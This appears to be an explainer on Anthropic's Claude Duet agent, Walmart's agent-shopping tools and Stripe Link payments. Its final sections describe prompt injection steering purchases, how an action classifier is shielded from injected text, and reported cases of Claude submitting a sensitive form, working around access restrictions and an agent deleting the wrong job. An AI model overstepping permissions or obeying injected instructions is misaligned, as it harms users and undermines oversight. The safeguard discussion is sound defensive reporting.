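# Claude Duet, Anthropic's purchasing agent, and Walmart's Agent Gateway (October 2026)

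## What did Anthropic and Walmart announce on 21 October 2026?

Claude Duet is a general work assistant app from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models. It monitors a user's email and other online services, reports what needs attention and carries out tasks, including buying things online with the user's approval. Anthropic opened it to a first, limited group of users on 21 October 2026. On the same day Walmart, the US retail chain, announced tools that let other companies' AI systems shop there on a customer's behalf. The news agency AFP covered both announcements in one story, and some of its headlines wrongly gave the impression that Anthropic had launched a shopping product, or perhaps its own version of Walmart's tools.

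### What each company released

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents "a new app where Claude works as a proactive agent". Unlike an ordinary chat program, the app contacts users without waiting for a question. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps, and during the day it writes only when something needs attention. Users can also give it jobs, such as Anthropic's examples of scheduling meetings and building sales forecasts or web apps. Claude Duet runs on iPhones, Android phones and the Claude website, and is included in Pro and Max, two of Anthropic's paid plans. At launch it was available only to US subscribers, who had to join a waitlist.

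Walmart announced Agent Profiles, the Walmart Agent Gateway and new terms for AI agents in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Rijo (2026) gives the company's reasons in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*. An AI agent that shops at Walmart today signs in with the customer's credentials, so the order history mixes the customer's purchases with the agent's. The agent also has to click through web pages designed for people, which is slow, and it can get stuck.

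Agent Profiles separate the orders by giving each agent its own record inside the customer's account. The customer either approves every purchase or sets a spending limit. Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples but, as Rijo points out, did not specify whether a limit covers one order, a day or a month. The Agent Gateway lets an agent's software search for goods and order them directly, without clicking. The terms are rules of conduct, and Walmart will block agents that break them.

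Very little of this was available on 21 October. Walmart promised Agent Profiles "in the next month". The Reuters report, which KSL ran as *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, presented the gateway as already launched, but Rijo found a Walmart page for companies that build agents that describes it as an early, invitation-only program. Reuters also quoted David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, who called buying through agents "experimental". That seems fair, since one side had a waitlist and the other a private beta.

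The products are also for opposite sides of a sale. Claude Duet works for a buyer, while the profiles and the gateway belong to a seller and do nothing until an agent uses them.

### Agents, connectors and research previews

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a multi-step task for a user. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which only answer questions. If a café owner needs paper cups, a chatbot can suggest a kind and a rough price, but the owner then does the shopping. An agent can search for cups, compare prices, put a box in the basket, and either pay or ask the owner first. The model picks a step, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user.

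Anthropic drew much the same contrast in January 2026, when it introduced Cowork, an earlier agent for office work. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), the company framed Cowork as a move from conversation to delegation, in which the user sets a task and Cowork makes a plan and carries it out. Delegation makes mistakes more serious because an agent may have sent an email or placed an order before the user notices the error, while a chatbot's bad answer does no harm until someone acts on it. Axios reported complaints from workers and managers that many AI tools produce error-ridden work that takes longer to fix. Anthropic replied that it had built Cowork so that the user could stay involved and steer.

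A connector is a link between Claude and an outside service that lets Claude read from the service or act in it. CIO Dive gives Gmail, Google Drive and Slack as examples, and reported that Claude looks for a connector first when a subscriber sends it a task to do on a computer. Some connectors only let Claude read, while others also let it make changes, so describing a service as "connected" doesn't make clear which is possible. Until July 2026, the Microsoft 365 connector only let Claude search and read. Then, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it gained tools that let Claude send email, manage calendar events and create files once an organisation's administrators had agreed. Access to Microsoft Teams stayed read-only.

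Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Walmart was adopting it for its own AI agents well before October, according to eWeek's *Walmart's Simplifying Shopping & Operations With AI 'Super Agents'*.

A research preview is an early release to a limited group, before general availability. Anthropic uses the label for features that it is still changing. When it let Claude operate subscribers' computers in March 2026, it planned to keep adjusting the feature based on feedback and advised people not to use it with sensitive information, according to Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*. Cowork's research preview lasted about twelve weeks. Anthropic released it to Max subscribers with Macs on 12 January 2026, extended it to Pro subscribers four days later, and made it generally available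 on 9 April. Claude Duet's preview may be shorter or longer, and Anthropic had recorded no change in its status as of 12 November.

### How two announcements became one story

At first, journalists covered the two launches separately. Schoon (2026), in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent*, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, compared the app with two rival products: Muse, a consumer agent from Meta, and Dots, a group of always-on agents from OpenAI. Reuters covered Walmart's tools and did not mention Anthropic. AFP also began with Walmart. The Jamaica Observer's *Walmart welcomes AI shopping agents* (2026), an early version of the AFP story, opens with a sentence about Walmart, Muse and Amazon.

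Less than 90 minutes later, The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, published an AFP version whose headline ended "as Anthropic launches its own". eNCA, a South African broadcaster, ran it the next morning as *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own* (2026). Outlets that covered Claude Duet separately did not mention Walmart in their headlines. PYMNTS, a payments news site, led with buying in *Anthropic's New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026), and Dotson (2026) led with the intended users in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*.

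| Time (UTC) | Source | Companies and products in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October, 20:45 | Schoon | Claude Duet, Muse, Dots |
| 21 October, 21:03 | Bonifacic | Claude Duet, Muse, Dots |
| 21 October, 21:13 | KSL (Reuters) | Walmart |
| 21 October, 21:21 | Jamaica Observer (AFP) | Walmart |
| 21 October, 22:47 | The Straits Times (AFP) | Walmart, Anthropic |
| 22 October, 00:59 | PYMNTS | Anthropic |
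| 22 October, 04:00 | eNCA (AFP) | Walmart, Anthropic |
| 22 October, 13:20 | Dotson | Claude Duet |

AFP probably supplied the five words about Anthropic that appear in both the Singaporean and South African headlines. Newspapers often write their own headlines for agency stories, but newsrooms in two countries are unlikely to have chosen the same five words independently. In the eNCA headline, Walmart welcomes "AI agents" and Anthropic launches "its own", which can only mean an AI agent.

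The Straits Times headline is more ambiguous because its first half is about "tools for AI agents to shop for customers". That half matches the Reuters headline at KSL word for word, so an editor may have combined wording from two agencies. "Its own" could mean that Anthropic launched its own agent, which is true; its own shopping agent, which is misleading; or its own tools for letting agents into a shop, similar to Walmart's gateway, which is false.

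The article itself is more careful than the headline and does not connect Claude Duet to Walmart. AFP mentioned Claude Duet in one sentence, in a passage about technology companies investing in agents, and described it as an agent that works in the background across connected apps and can make online purchases with approval.

### Whether the companies planned it together

Neither Anthropic nor Walmart described the launches as coordinated, and the only documented link is the shared date. Rijo quotes Walmart's list of AI products it already works with as "Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others", which doesn't establish whether Claude is included. Walmart's adoption of MCP isn't evidence of a joint plan either, because any company can use an open standard.

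The calendar offers a duller explanation. Large companies were releasing agents every few weeks that autumn:

- **8 September 2026:** Meta launched Muse.
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI launched Dots.
- **21 October 2026:** Anthropic opened the research preview of Claude Duet, and Walmart announced Agent Profiles, the Agent Gateway and its terms for agents.

Walmart also had the holiday season to plan for. Rijo observes that a launch "in the next month" would put Agent Profiles in customers' accounts by late November, just before the busiest weeks of the year. With so many launches in such a short time, chance is enough to explain why two fell on the same Wednesday.

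### Is Claude Duet a shopping agent?

The label has some merit. Claude Duet can pay for goods online, which an editor at PYMNTS considered the most newsworthy thing about it. The app is also part of what the industry calls agent commerce, meaning buying and selling in which an AI agent does some or all of the searching, choosing and paying. In AFP's story, shopping was the only detailed example of what agents do.

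But the label describes only one of the product's functions. Anthropic built the app for professionals and people running small businesses who have too much to keep track of, and it mostly helps them decide what deserves their time. Even the PYMNTS article, below its headline, starts by describing a "proactive agent" for those same users and gives business supplies as an example of its work. The entry for Claude Duet in Anthropic's release notes does not mention buying.

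The label "shopping agent" seems a poor fit, because a shopping agent's main purpose is to buy, and most of what Anthropic advertised would work without the ability to pay. The app would still send the morning brief, watch the user's connected apps, arrange meetings and build forecasts.

"Purchasing agent" has a similar problem, because in ordinary business English it means an employee whose whole job is buying for a firm. Claude Duet is closer to an office assistant who can reorder paper cups once the owner has agreed. The phrase "proactive AI agent for professionals", from Dotson's headline, is the closest to an accurate short description.

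## What is Claude Duet, and how does it work?

Claude Duet runs on a subscriber's existing Claude account but has its own app. Anthropic designed it around Claude Opus 5.5, released a month earlier, on 22 September 2026. Users can't choose a different model, according to *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own* (Vonk, 2026). Vonk, a blogger in the Netherlands, worked from Anthropic's documentation because the app isn't available there.

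Opus 5.5 is a sensible choice for an agent that works when nobody is typing, because it is cheap for its ability. Anthropic says in its release notes that the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. Three weeks earlier, the company had called Fable 5.1 one of the world's two most advanced models. Opus 5.5 also costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5, and the saving can be larger on long jobs. *Building always-on agents* (2026), Anthropic's guide for software developers, reports a saving of 78% per solved task on one benchmark of long coding problems.

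### Who can use it, and what it costs

During the preview, Duet costs nothing beyond a US Pro or Max subscription. Willison (2026) reported in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that in January Pro cost $20 a month and Max cost $100 or $200. Shao (2026) notes in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* that Anthropic has not said what it will charge for Duet after the preview.

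Customers on Team and Enterprise, the plans for organisations, have to wait. This leaves out many of the professionals Anthropic built the app for, because they use Claude through an employer. The early users are probably freelancers, owners of small firms and enthusiasts who pay for Claude themselves. Shao suggests that computing capacity could affect how quickly Anthropic lets people in. The company acknowledged in April that rapid growth had strained its systems, but it has not linked the waitlist to a shortage.

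Little seems to have changed since the launch. Ten days later, Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (2026) was still written for people without access. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Anthropic had opened Duet to other plans or countries, set a price or changed the model. It may have admitted many more users from the waitlist without announcing it.

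Anthropic split its Max plan into two plans, Max and Ultra, on 30 October. According to an editor's note on an older Anthropic article, *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), "Max" in that article covers both. If the same applies to the Duet announcement, which also predates the split, Ultra subscribers are eligible too.

### A day with Claude Duet

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, uses a sample conversation to show how a day with Duet is supposed to go. The user runs a café company that is opening a Chicago branch and raising money from investors. Nearly everything in the conversation goes right because it is advertising.

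The day begins with the morning brief, which has five items. A job candidate has another offer that expires at 6 p.m. A customer wants different terms on a $410,000 renewal. The cafés had 27 wrong delivery orders over the weekend, and Duet has drafted the refunds. Investors meet on Thursday, and the slides are ready except for two that the owner should review. The Chicago branch needs a $640 health permit.

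The owner turns to Chicago. Duet has built a checklist of 41 tasks from the company's last two openings. Thirty-three are finished or on schedule, Duet is watching seven more, and only the permit needs the owner's attention. Duet has filled in the county's form and will pay the fee once the owner approves.

The owner next gives Duet investor-related work by chat. The folder of company documents has 23 of the 26 files it should contain. Duet can fetch two of the missing files, but the third, a set of board minutes, needs the owner's sign-off. The owner types "Pull them" and the count rises to 25. Duet also splits a slide in two when the owner complains that it is too busy. When the owner asks Duet to send the slides to an investor, it writes the email and checks before sending it.

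For the rest of the day, Duet checks the connected apps every few hours and writes to the owner only if something needs their attention. Vonk says Anthropic expects it to catch things such as unpaid customer bills, emails and Slack messages that the owner has overlooked, and payroll. The app has one main conversation, by text or voice, and users can add channels, which are separate threads for particular topics. The threads share the same memory. One tab shows jobs in progress and another holds finished work, such as a financial model or a set of slides. Only the user can mark a job as done.

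### What happens while the user is away

Duet works on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that has its own web browser. The machine doesn't depend on the user's devices, so a job someone starts from a phone continues after the phone is off.

Claude could do this before Duet. In July 2026 Anthropic moved its earlier office agent, Cowork, to remote computers, where it could run scheduled tasks even when none of the user's devices were online. The difference, according to Vonk, is that Duet can start the conversation. A scheduled task runs at a set time and does what the user specified, while Duet also has to judge whether anything it finds is worth messaging the user about.

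Duet reportedly checks apps only every few hours, so the label "always-on", which some journalists have used, is misleading. The Stochastic Parrot's *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the launch coverage, found the label in a headline at the publication Every and the interval in reports from five other outlets.

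Anthropic says in its guide for developers that an always-on agent "is not actually 'always on.'" It sleeps most of the time, until an event such as a timer or the end of a background job wakes it. The software then starts a session, the model works through the task, and the agent saves a record of what happened before going back to sleep. The next run can use that record, so the agent seems to the user to have been running all along.

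The guide also recommends putting events in a queue instead of having them wake the agent directly. Without a queue, two events that arrive together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. This is general advice that Anthropic does not present as a description of Duet, but Duet's periodic checks fit the pattern.

The background checks are hours apart because they count towards the subscriber's usage limits, which Duet shares with ordinary Claude chats. A subscriber who sends no messages all day still uses up part of the allowance. According to Shao, Anthropic explained that continual checking would reach the limits much faster.

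Because Duet checks email only at intervals, it can find urgent messages too late. For example, if it checks at 3:15 p.m. and again at 6:15, and the café owner's candidate writes at 3:30 about an offer that expires at 6, Duet finds the email 15 minutes after the deadline. Anyone who expects urgent messages still has to watch their own inbox.

### What carries over from Claude

A new user has almost nothing to set up, because Duet starts with the memory, skills and connected apps from the user's Claude account.

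Claude's memory consists of separate entries about the user, which Claude reads and updates during conversations. Users can edit or delete these entries in the settings, and memory excludes topics such as health or beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. Skills are specialised instructions and workflows, such as a firm's rules for writing a quotation.

This is convenient, but it also means Duet uses permissions that people may have granted for other purposes. Someone who linked a Gmail account months ago so that Claude could find one lost message will, with Duet, have an agent looking through that account several times a day. It's a good idea for new users to review which accounts they have connected.

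Anthropic advertises that Duet works with "more than 6,000 connectors and plugins", which does not necessarily mean 6,000 services. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* defines a plugin as a package that can bundle connectors, skills, commands and sub-agents (helper agents for particular jobs). Some plugins may therefore contain connectors that Anthropic has also counted separately.

The figure isn't a count of shops either. Beneath it, Anthropic displays the logos of 15 services, including Gmail, Slack, QuickBooks, Docusign and Notion. None of the 15 is a retailer where the café owner could order paper cups. Shopify is included, but it sells software for running online stores.

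### Acting through a connector or a browser

Duet can act on an outside service through a connector or through its browser, and either route can lead to a purchase.

Suppose the café owner's supplier offers a connector with tools for searching and ordering. Duet sends the supplier's system a request for 12-ounce cups and gets back a list that clearly labels each product's name, pack size and price. It then sends an order for the chosen product. The exchange is quick, and Duet is unlikely to mistake the price of one pack for the price of a case. However, Duet can do only what the supplier's tools allow. If the connector has a search tool but no ordering tool, Duet can find the cups but can't buy them that way.

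If the supplier has only a website, Duet has to use the browser. It searches the shop's site, chooses a product, puts it in the basket and fills in the checkout form, much as a person would. This works at far more shops, since nearly all have websites, but it is slower and more can go wrong. A pop-up may cover a button, or a monthly subscription may be preselected. The shop may also require a login or block automated visitors.

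For the health permit in Anthropic's sample, Duet filled in a county government's form. It probably used a browser, since few counties are likely to offer a connector, but Anthropic does not specify the method.

Claude's earlier computer-use feature falls back on the browser, mouse and keyboard when it finds no connector for a job, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Duet also seems to prefer connectors. fig.blue's *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026), an independent user's review, found that Duet relied on Claude's existing connectors and never asked for the reviewer's passwords.

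Users can't watch Duet's browser or take control of it. They depend on Duet to correctly report the basket, the delivery date and any extra charges, which they would see before paying if they shopped online themselves. This makes the approval request before a payment more important.

### The limits Anthropic admits

Anthropic has been fairly open about Duet's weaknesses. Dotson reports that Duet may misread an email thread or misjudge what is urgent. Anthropic also designed it mainly for work, so it gives lower priority to personal errands such as booking tickets. That is a notable weakness in an app that some headlines presented as a shopper, because booking tickets is one of the more obvious tasks for a shopping agent.

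Misjudging urgency may be a worse fault than misreading a thread. If Duet misreads a thread and drafts a foolish reply, the user can spot the mistake before approving the email. If it wrongly decides that a message can wait, it sends no alert, just as it would on a day when nothing happened. The user finds out only by reading the inbox, the chore Duet is supposed to take over. The gaps between checks make this worse, since silence can also mean that Duet hasn't looked yet.

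### What users have found

Anthropic's staff gave the first accounts of using Duet. Boris Cherny, who works on the programming tool Claude Code, talks through his to-do list with it on walks. Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses it to schedule interviews with users and to release code. These examples show what the app can do for people who know it well, but they come from employees promoting their own product.

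There is little independent evidence about Duet. The Stochastic Parrot counted two hands-on reviews in the launch coverage and said they judged whether an agent has to nudge its user to count as proactive. A review on fig.blue followed on 29 October. The reviewer, who signs himself Nathan and has no affiliation with Anthropic, had already seriously tried Muse, OpenAI's Dots and several other assistants. He wrote that he hadn't wanted to like Duet, but found it the first that was "more useful than tedious".

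Nathan used Duet mainly to manage programming work. He found it faster than any other Claude app he had tried with an Opus model, and he liked its short replies. He was most enthusiastic about the channels, which Duet created and organised for him, so he no longer had to remember which agent was working on what. He could also keep his projects apart by limiting each channel to particular repositories on GitHub, a site for storing code. The top level of the app had an overview of all his work but no detailed access. The channels had more access and could start narrower threads for individual coding jobs.

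He also found that some running threads did not appear in the app. Duet sometimes started work without the repository access he had given it, possibly because the permission had not yet taken effect. He dismissed the voice mode as "glorified speech-to-text" and preferred the one in Dots. This can be consistent with Cherny's experience, since dictation is enough for going through a to-do list.

Even so, within eight days Duet was already replacing most of Nathan's other AI tools. He acknowledged that Duet suited his kind of work and that Muse might be better for other people. He is also a programmer who already runs several agents at once, unlike the overloaded business owner in Anthropic's advertising. He did not mention the morning brief or report buying anything.

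## How does Claude Duet pay for a purchase?

In Anthropic's demonstration, Claude Duet pays with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. People save their cards and bank accounts in Link, and an agent connected to the wallet requests money for each purchase. Stripe moves the money, and Anthropic does not appear to handle it.

### The $640 health permit

In the café owner's sample conversation, Duet fills in the county's form, and then a panel appears with the $640 permit fee, the words "Expires in 8 min", and two buttons, "Approve in Link" and "Not now". The panel then changes to "Paid", and Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November.

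Anthropic doesn't describe what happens between the button and the confirmation. Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, describes the usual steps. The table combines Anthropic's account with Stripe's and assumes that Duet follows Stripe's standard procedure.

| Step | What the owner sees | What Duet does | Who moves the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The $640 fee and two buttons | Sends Link a request for $640 | Nobody yet |
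| Approval | Link's approval screen | Waits for Link's answer | Link has $640 authorised on the owner's card or account |
| Payment | Nothing new | Gets a one-time card number or code from Link and enters it on the county's site | Stripe pays the county and charges the owner |
| Confirmation | "Paid" | Reports the payment and requests an inspection date | Nobody |

Choosing "Not now" presumably ends the request without a charge. Ignoring the panel also avoids a charge, since Link takes no money for a request that expires.

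It isn't clear where the eight minutes come from. Stripe gives customers 30 minutes to respond, while Link's help page gives 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another. Developers can also set a different expiry time. Even 30 minutes is short for an agent that works while its user is busy. If Duet sent a request at the start of its user's two-hour meeting, the request would probably expire before the meeting ended, and the user would have to ask Duet to try again.

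### How Link gives an agent money to spend

In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe's announcement of the wallet for agents, Hill explains that agents have to use the payment methods shops already accept for now, because payment systems designed for machines are still spreading.

The user connects an agent once, by signing in to Link and granting the agent access. The agent then begins each purchase with a spend request, giving the amount and explaining, in at least 100 characters, what it is buying and why. Link shows the request to the user, who approves it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey (a login key stored on a device). Link does not accept a password for this step, to make sure that a human is approving.

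After approval, Link releases a credential that works for one purchase. By default this is a virtual card, a card number with no physical card, which the agent types into the shop's checkout form. Some shops that take payments through Stripe also accept a Link Pay Token, a code that goes into a hidden field on the checkout page and supplies the payment details and addresses. Sellers that deal directly with software can accept a shared payment token, which the agent's software sends to the seller's software without opening a checkout page.

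A virtual card can be used for only one payment, and the one in Stripe's example expires 12 hours after the request. A Link Pay Token is valid for 30 minutes at most. Link can also restrict a credential to a particular seller, currency and amount.

If the price rises after approval, the agent has to ask again. Suppose the café owner approves $84 for paper cups and the checkout then adds $9 for delivery. Duet would have to change the request to $93 and get a second approval before using the card. If Link can't raise the amount, the agent has to cancel the request and start over.

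Link describes the user's approval as covering only the proposed amount, and holds the user responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them. The agent also writes the description on the approval screen. If Duet mistakes 8-ounce cups for 12-ounce ones and puts them in the basket, the description will probably list them as 12-ounce, and the user can't look at Duet's browser to check.

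### Does Duet use single-use cards?

Duet probably pays with Stripe's Link wallet, at least on ordinary websites, but neither Anthropic nor Stripe appears to have confirmed it. The panel in the demonstration shows "Pay with Link", and Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists Anthropic alongside the agents Muse, Grok Bot, Instinct and Town. Anthropic was already on that list on 27 October, six days after Duet's launch. The list does not mention Duet by name, but Claude Cowork appears separately, under a tool for people who build or run their own agents, so "Anthropic" most likely means Duet.

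By 2 December, Link was also advertising that its app creates a virtual card number for every purchase. This is probably a simplification, because Stripe advises developers to use a Link Pay Token instead of a virtual card wherever the checkout supports one. A county website with an ordinary card form would need the virtual card.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. According to reports in August 2026, xAI's Grok Bot paid with single-use Link cards, but Link offers several credentials and Anthropic could have chosen a different one. Stripe's logo also appears among Duet's connectors, but that connector may be for businesses that use Stripe to collect payments from their own customers. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* explains that the wallet runs on a separate system from Stripe's main one and has its own sign-in.

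Link may not be Duet's only way to pay. Many shops store customers' cards, and an agent signed in to a customer's account could place an order without a new credential. There is no documentation on whether Duet is allowed to do this.

### Why this suits an agent that must not share card numbers

Anthropic instructs Duet never to share full card numbers, so Duet can't enter the user's own card number in an ordinary checkout form. Link lets Duet pay without that number. Hill says the agent doesn't get access to the user's raw payment details, and Stripe's terms let an agent see only a card's name and last four digits.

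The arrangement also limits the damage from a leak. If a dishonest website tricked an agent into revealing the owner's real card number, a thief could keep using it until the bank cancelled the card. A thief who stole the number of one of Duet's virtual cards could make only a single purchase within the approved amount, and none at all if Duet had already used the card.

A virtual card number is still a full card number, though, and Duet has to give it to the shop. So Anthropic must have either made an exception for these numbers or kept them away from the model. Stripe recommends keeping them away from the model when an agent runs on a company's servers, as Duet does. The software saves the card details to a protected file so that they don't end up in the model's conversation or in stored records. A Link Pay Token avoids the problem because it contains no card number. Anthropic has not said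 which method Duet uses.

### Shops, spending limits and subscriptions

There doesn't seem to be a list of shops where Duet can pay. According to Link, agents can buy from most websites, but some sites block automated purchases and Link may restrict certain kinds of goods. Duet's users must be in the United States, but sellers can be in other countries.

Anthropic has not published a maximum purchase for Duet. Stripe's system has separate limits for a single transaction, a day and 30 days, though some accounts may have no limit. The limits depend on the user's buying history and on the agent, and Link says that users can't have them raised. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand for Muse was so high that Zuckerberg had to get Stripe to raise credit limits. If those are the same limits, a large agent company can get them raised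 even though its users can't.

Subscriptions are harder to predict. A single-use card should decline the next month's charge, which would protect a user whose agent overlooked a preselected subscription. But Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) warns that disconnecting an agent may not stop recurring payments the user has already approved. Some of Link's payment methods must therefore allow repeat charges. Stripe does not refund unused subscriptions unless the law requires it, so a user who wants to end one should cancel with the seller.

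The terms also let users connect an agent to Link only for personal use, unless Stripe agrees otherwise, but the permit in Anthropic's advertised example is for a café company. Stripe may well have agreed to this, and its general terms anticipate some business use of its consumer services. However, neither company seems to have published such an agreement, so a business owner would be wise to check before putting company purchases through Link.

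### Who pays when Duet buys the wrong thing

Stripe's terms make users responsible for an agent's purchases as if they had made them personally. The terms took effect on 20 October 2026, the day before Duet's launch. Users are responsible even if a purchase results from a bug, a misunderstanding or a hallucination (false information that an AI model produces), or goes against their instructions. The only exception is a technical failure on Stripe's side. Connecting an agent also counts as authorising its purchases, so Link's protection for US consumers against unauthorised transactions doesn't cover them.

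If Duet buys 8-ounce cups when the owner asked for 12-ounce ones, Link won't consider a refund because the agent made the mistake. It directs the owner to the agent's maker, Anthropic, which does not appear to have promised compensation for Duet's errors. The owner can return the cups if the shop allows it, but may have to pay for postage and a restocking fee. The owner can also dispute the charge through the bank, but the case would be weak because the shop delivered what Duet ordered.

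Link is more helpful with faulty charges. It may refund a user who paid twice, whose agent made a purchase after being disconnected, or whose payment went through without biometric approval. The user has to try the merchant first and apply to Link within 120 days, and Link won't review a charge that the user has already disputed with a bank. Link decides case by case and refunds at most $500 per transaction. If the county charged the café owner twice for the permit, Link could cover only $500 of the extra $640, leaving the owner to recover the other $140 from the county or the bank.

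The merchant might send a refund to the virtual card, and Link then has to return the money to the card or account the user originally paid from. Link advises users to keep the merchant's confirmation in case the money doesn't arrive.

### Why banks and card networks are uneasy about Stripe

Stripe's method puts Stripe between the user and the shop. When a person types a card number into a shop's website, the shop charges that card. With a virtual card, there are two payments. Stripe pays the shop with the virtual card and charges the user's own card to recover the money, so the shop never handles the user's card. Stripe warns in its terms that users will not receive their usual card rewards on these purchases.

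*Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* (Yang, The Information, October 2026) reported that Stripe had taken a lead in how agents pay, and that this worried the large card companies. They have little reason to fear losing the payments, because a virtual card can still run on their networks, as the Visa in Stripe's example does. The greater risk is probably that Stripe will come between them and their cardholders and decide which card an agent uses.

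Mastercard wants agents to pay instead with tokenised versions of the cards that consumers have chosen, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Each token is a substitute number for the user's own card, so the agent still doesn't see the real number, but the user keeps the rewards. Stripe does not seem opposed to the idea, since Hill listed support for "agentic tokens" among the features that Link would add.

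Merchants object that Stripe's virtual card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November. If purchases by agents become common, merchants may pass on that cost or refuse such cards.

For now, Stripe's approach has one clear advantage because its virtual cards get past JPMorgan Chase, which blocks purchases when a customer has given an agent the card number directly. Link may therefore be the only way for a Duet user to pay with a JPMorgan card. Agents are already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

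## What stops Claude Duet from making a purchase the user did not want?

The main safeguard is a rule that Duet must get the user's approval for every payment. Anthropic also runs automated checks on what Duet does and sends, and keeps passwords away from the AI model. It has published test results for some of these safeguards in other Claude products, but apparently none for Duet itself.

### How an unwanted purchase could happen

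Duet could misunderstand the café owner and treat a note for later, such as "we're running low on cups", as an order. Hidden instructions in a web page or email could also mislead Duet into buying something else or using a different seller, an attack called prompt injection. Or the owner's card number or password could leak, and a thief could buy things without using Duet.

An agent can understand the user's goal but go further than the user would allow, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "overeager" behaviour. In one example from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An agent that reordered "the usual cups" by choosing the product with the closest name would make the same error.

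Claude has overstepped on real websites too. Twelve days before Duet's launch, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In other cases, it had worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic found these cases in its own tests and internal use, and says they had minimal effects. They still matter for Duet because it has to submit a form to check out at any shop without a connector.

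### The approval card

Duet shows the user an approval card before a sensitive action. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients of a message. *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives examples of actions that need approval: sending a message, making a payment, signing a document and deleting content.

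Duet has to ask for approval every time it takes certain actions, including making payments and creating accounts. If the café's owner approves a box of cups in October, that approval doesn't cover another box in November. The same rule applies when Duet works in the background. It could notice at 3 a.m. that the café was short of cups and fill a basket, but it couldn't pay until the owner approved.

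The card helps against both misunderstandings and prompt injection because the owner can notice a wrong amount or an unfamiliar seller. Anthropic keeps the card outside the model, so nothing Duet reads can approve a payment, even if a malicious page persuades Duet to request one. Link's own approval step stops such a page in the same way.

The card is little help once a card number has leaked, because the thief can use the number without going through Duet.

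### What Duet may not do even with approval

Duet may not access someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves. These bans matter most when the user makes the mistake. In a common fraud, a criminal posing as a supplier emails a business and asks it to pay its next bill into a new bank account. An owner who believed the email might approve the transfer, but Duet should still refuse to make it. Bank transfers are usually harder to recover than card payments, which may be why Anthropic allows card payments but not transfers.

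The bans do not cover a dishonest shop that takes cards. The owner would have to spot that problem on the approval card.

Anthropic has not explained how it enforces the bans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of actions that an automated check in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, should never approve. Duet may use the same method. If so, a ban would work only when the check recognised the forbidden action.

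### The action classifier

The action classifier is a separate automated check on whether an action matches what the user wanted. Anthropic says Duet uses Claude Code's "auto mode classifier", which approves or blocks actions there so that programmers don't have to review each one.

In Claude Code, the classifier is an AI model that sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them don't reach the classifier. If a web page tricked Duet into ordering gift cards instead of paper cups, the classifier would see a request for cups and an order for gift cards. It should block the order without needing to know what caused it.

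If Duet's classifier works the same way, it doesn't receive the shop's page, so it can't check whether the cups in the basket hold 8 ounces or 12. It is probably better at catching a purchase nobody asked for than one that differs slightly from what the owner asked for.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to interpret permission narrowly. It is to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. By the same logic, "are we low on cups?" should not lead to an order.

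The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and may allow it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

A programmer normally starts a Claude Code job by typing a request, which the classifier can compare with the agent's actions. Duet sometimes starts work without a request, and Anthropic has not explained how the classifier judges the user's intent in those cases. This gap matters less for purchases, since the owner has to approve the payment.

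### Passwords, sign-in tokens and private information

Anthropic protects passwords by preventing the model from accessing them. When the user signs in to a website for Duet, they type the password into a form in the Claude app. The form encrypts the password and sends it directly to Duet's browser, which enters it on the site.

Connected apps use sign-in tokens instead of passwords. A separate service adds the token when Duet sends a request, so the token never enters the workspace where Duet runs. Anthropic also plans to support the password manager 1Password.

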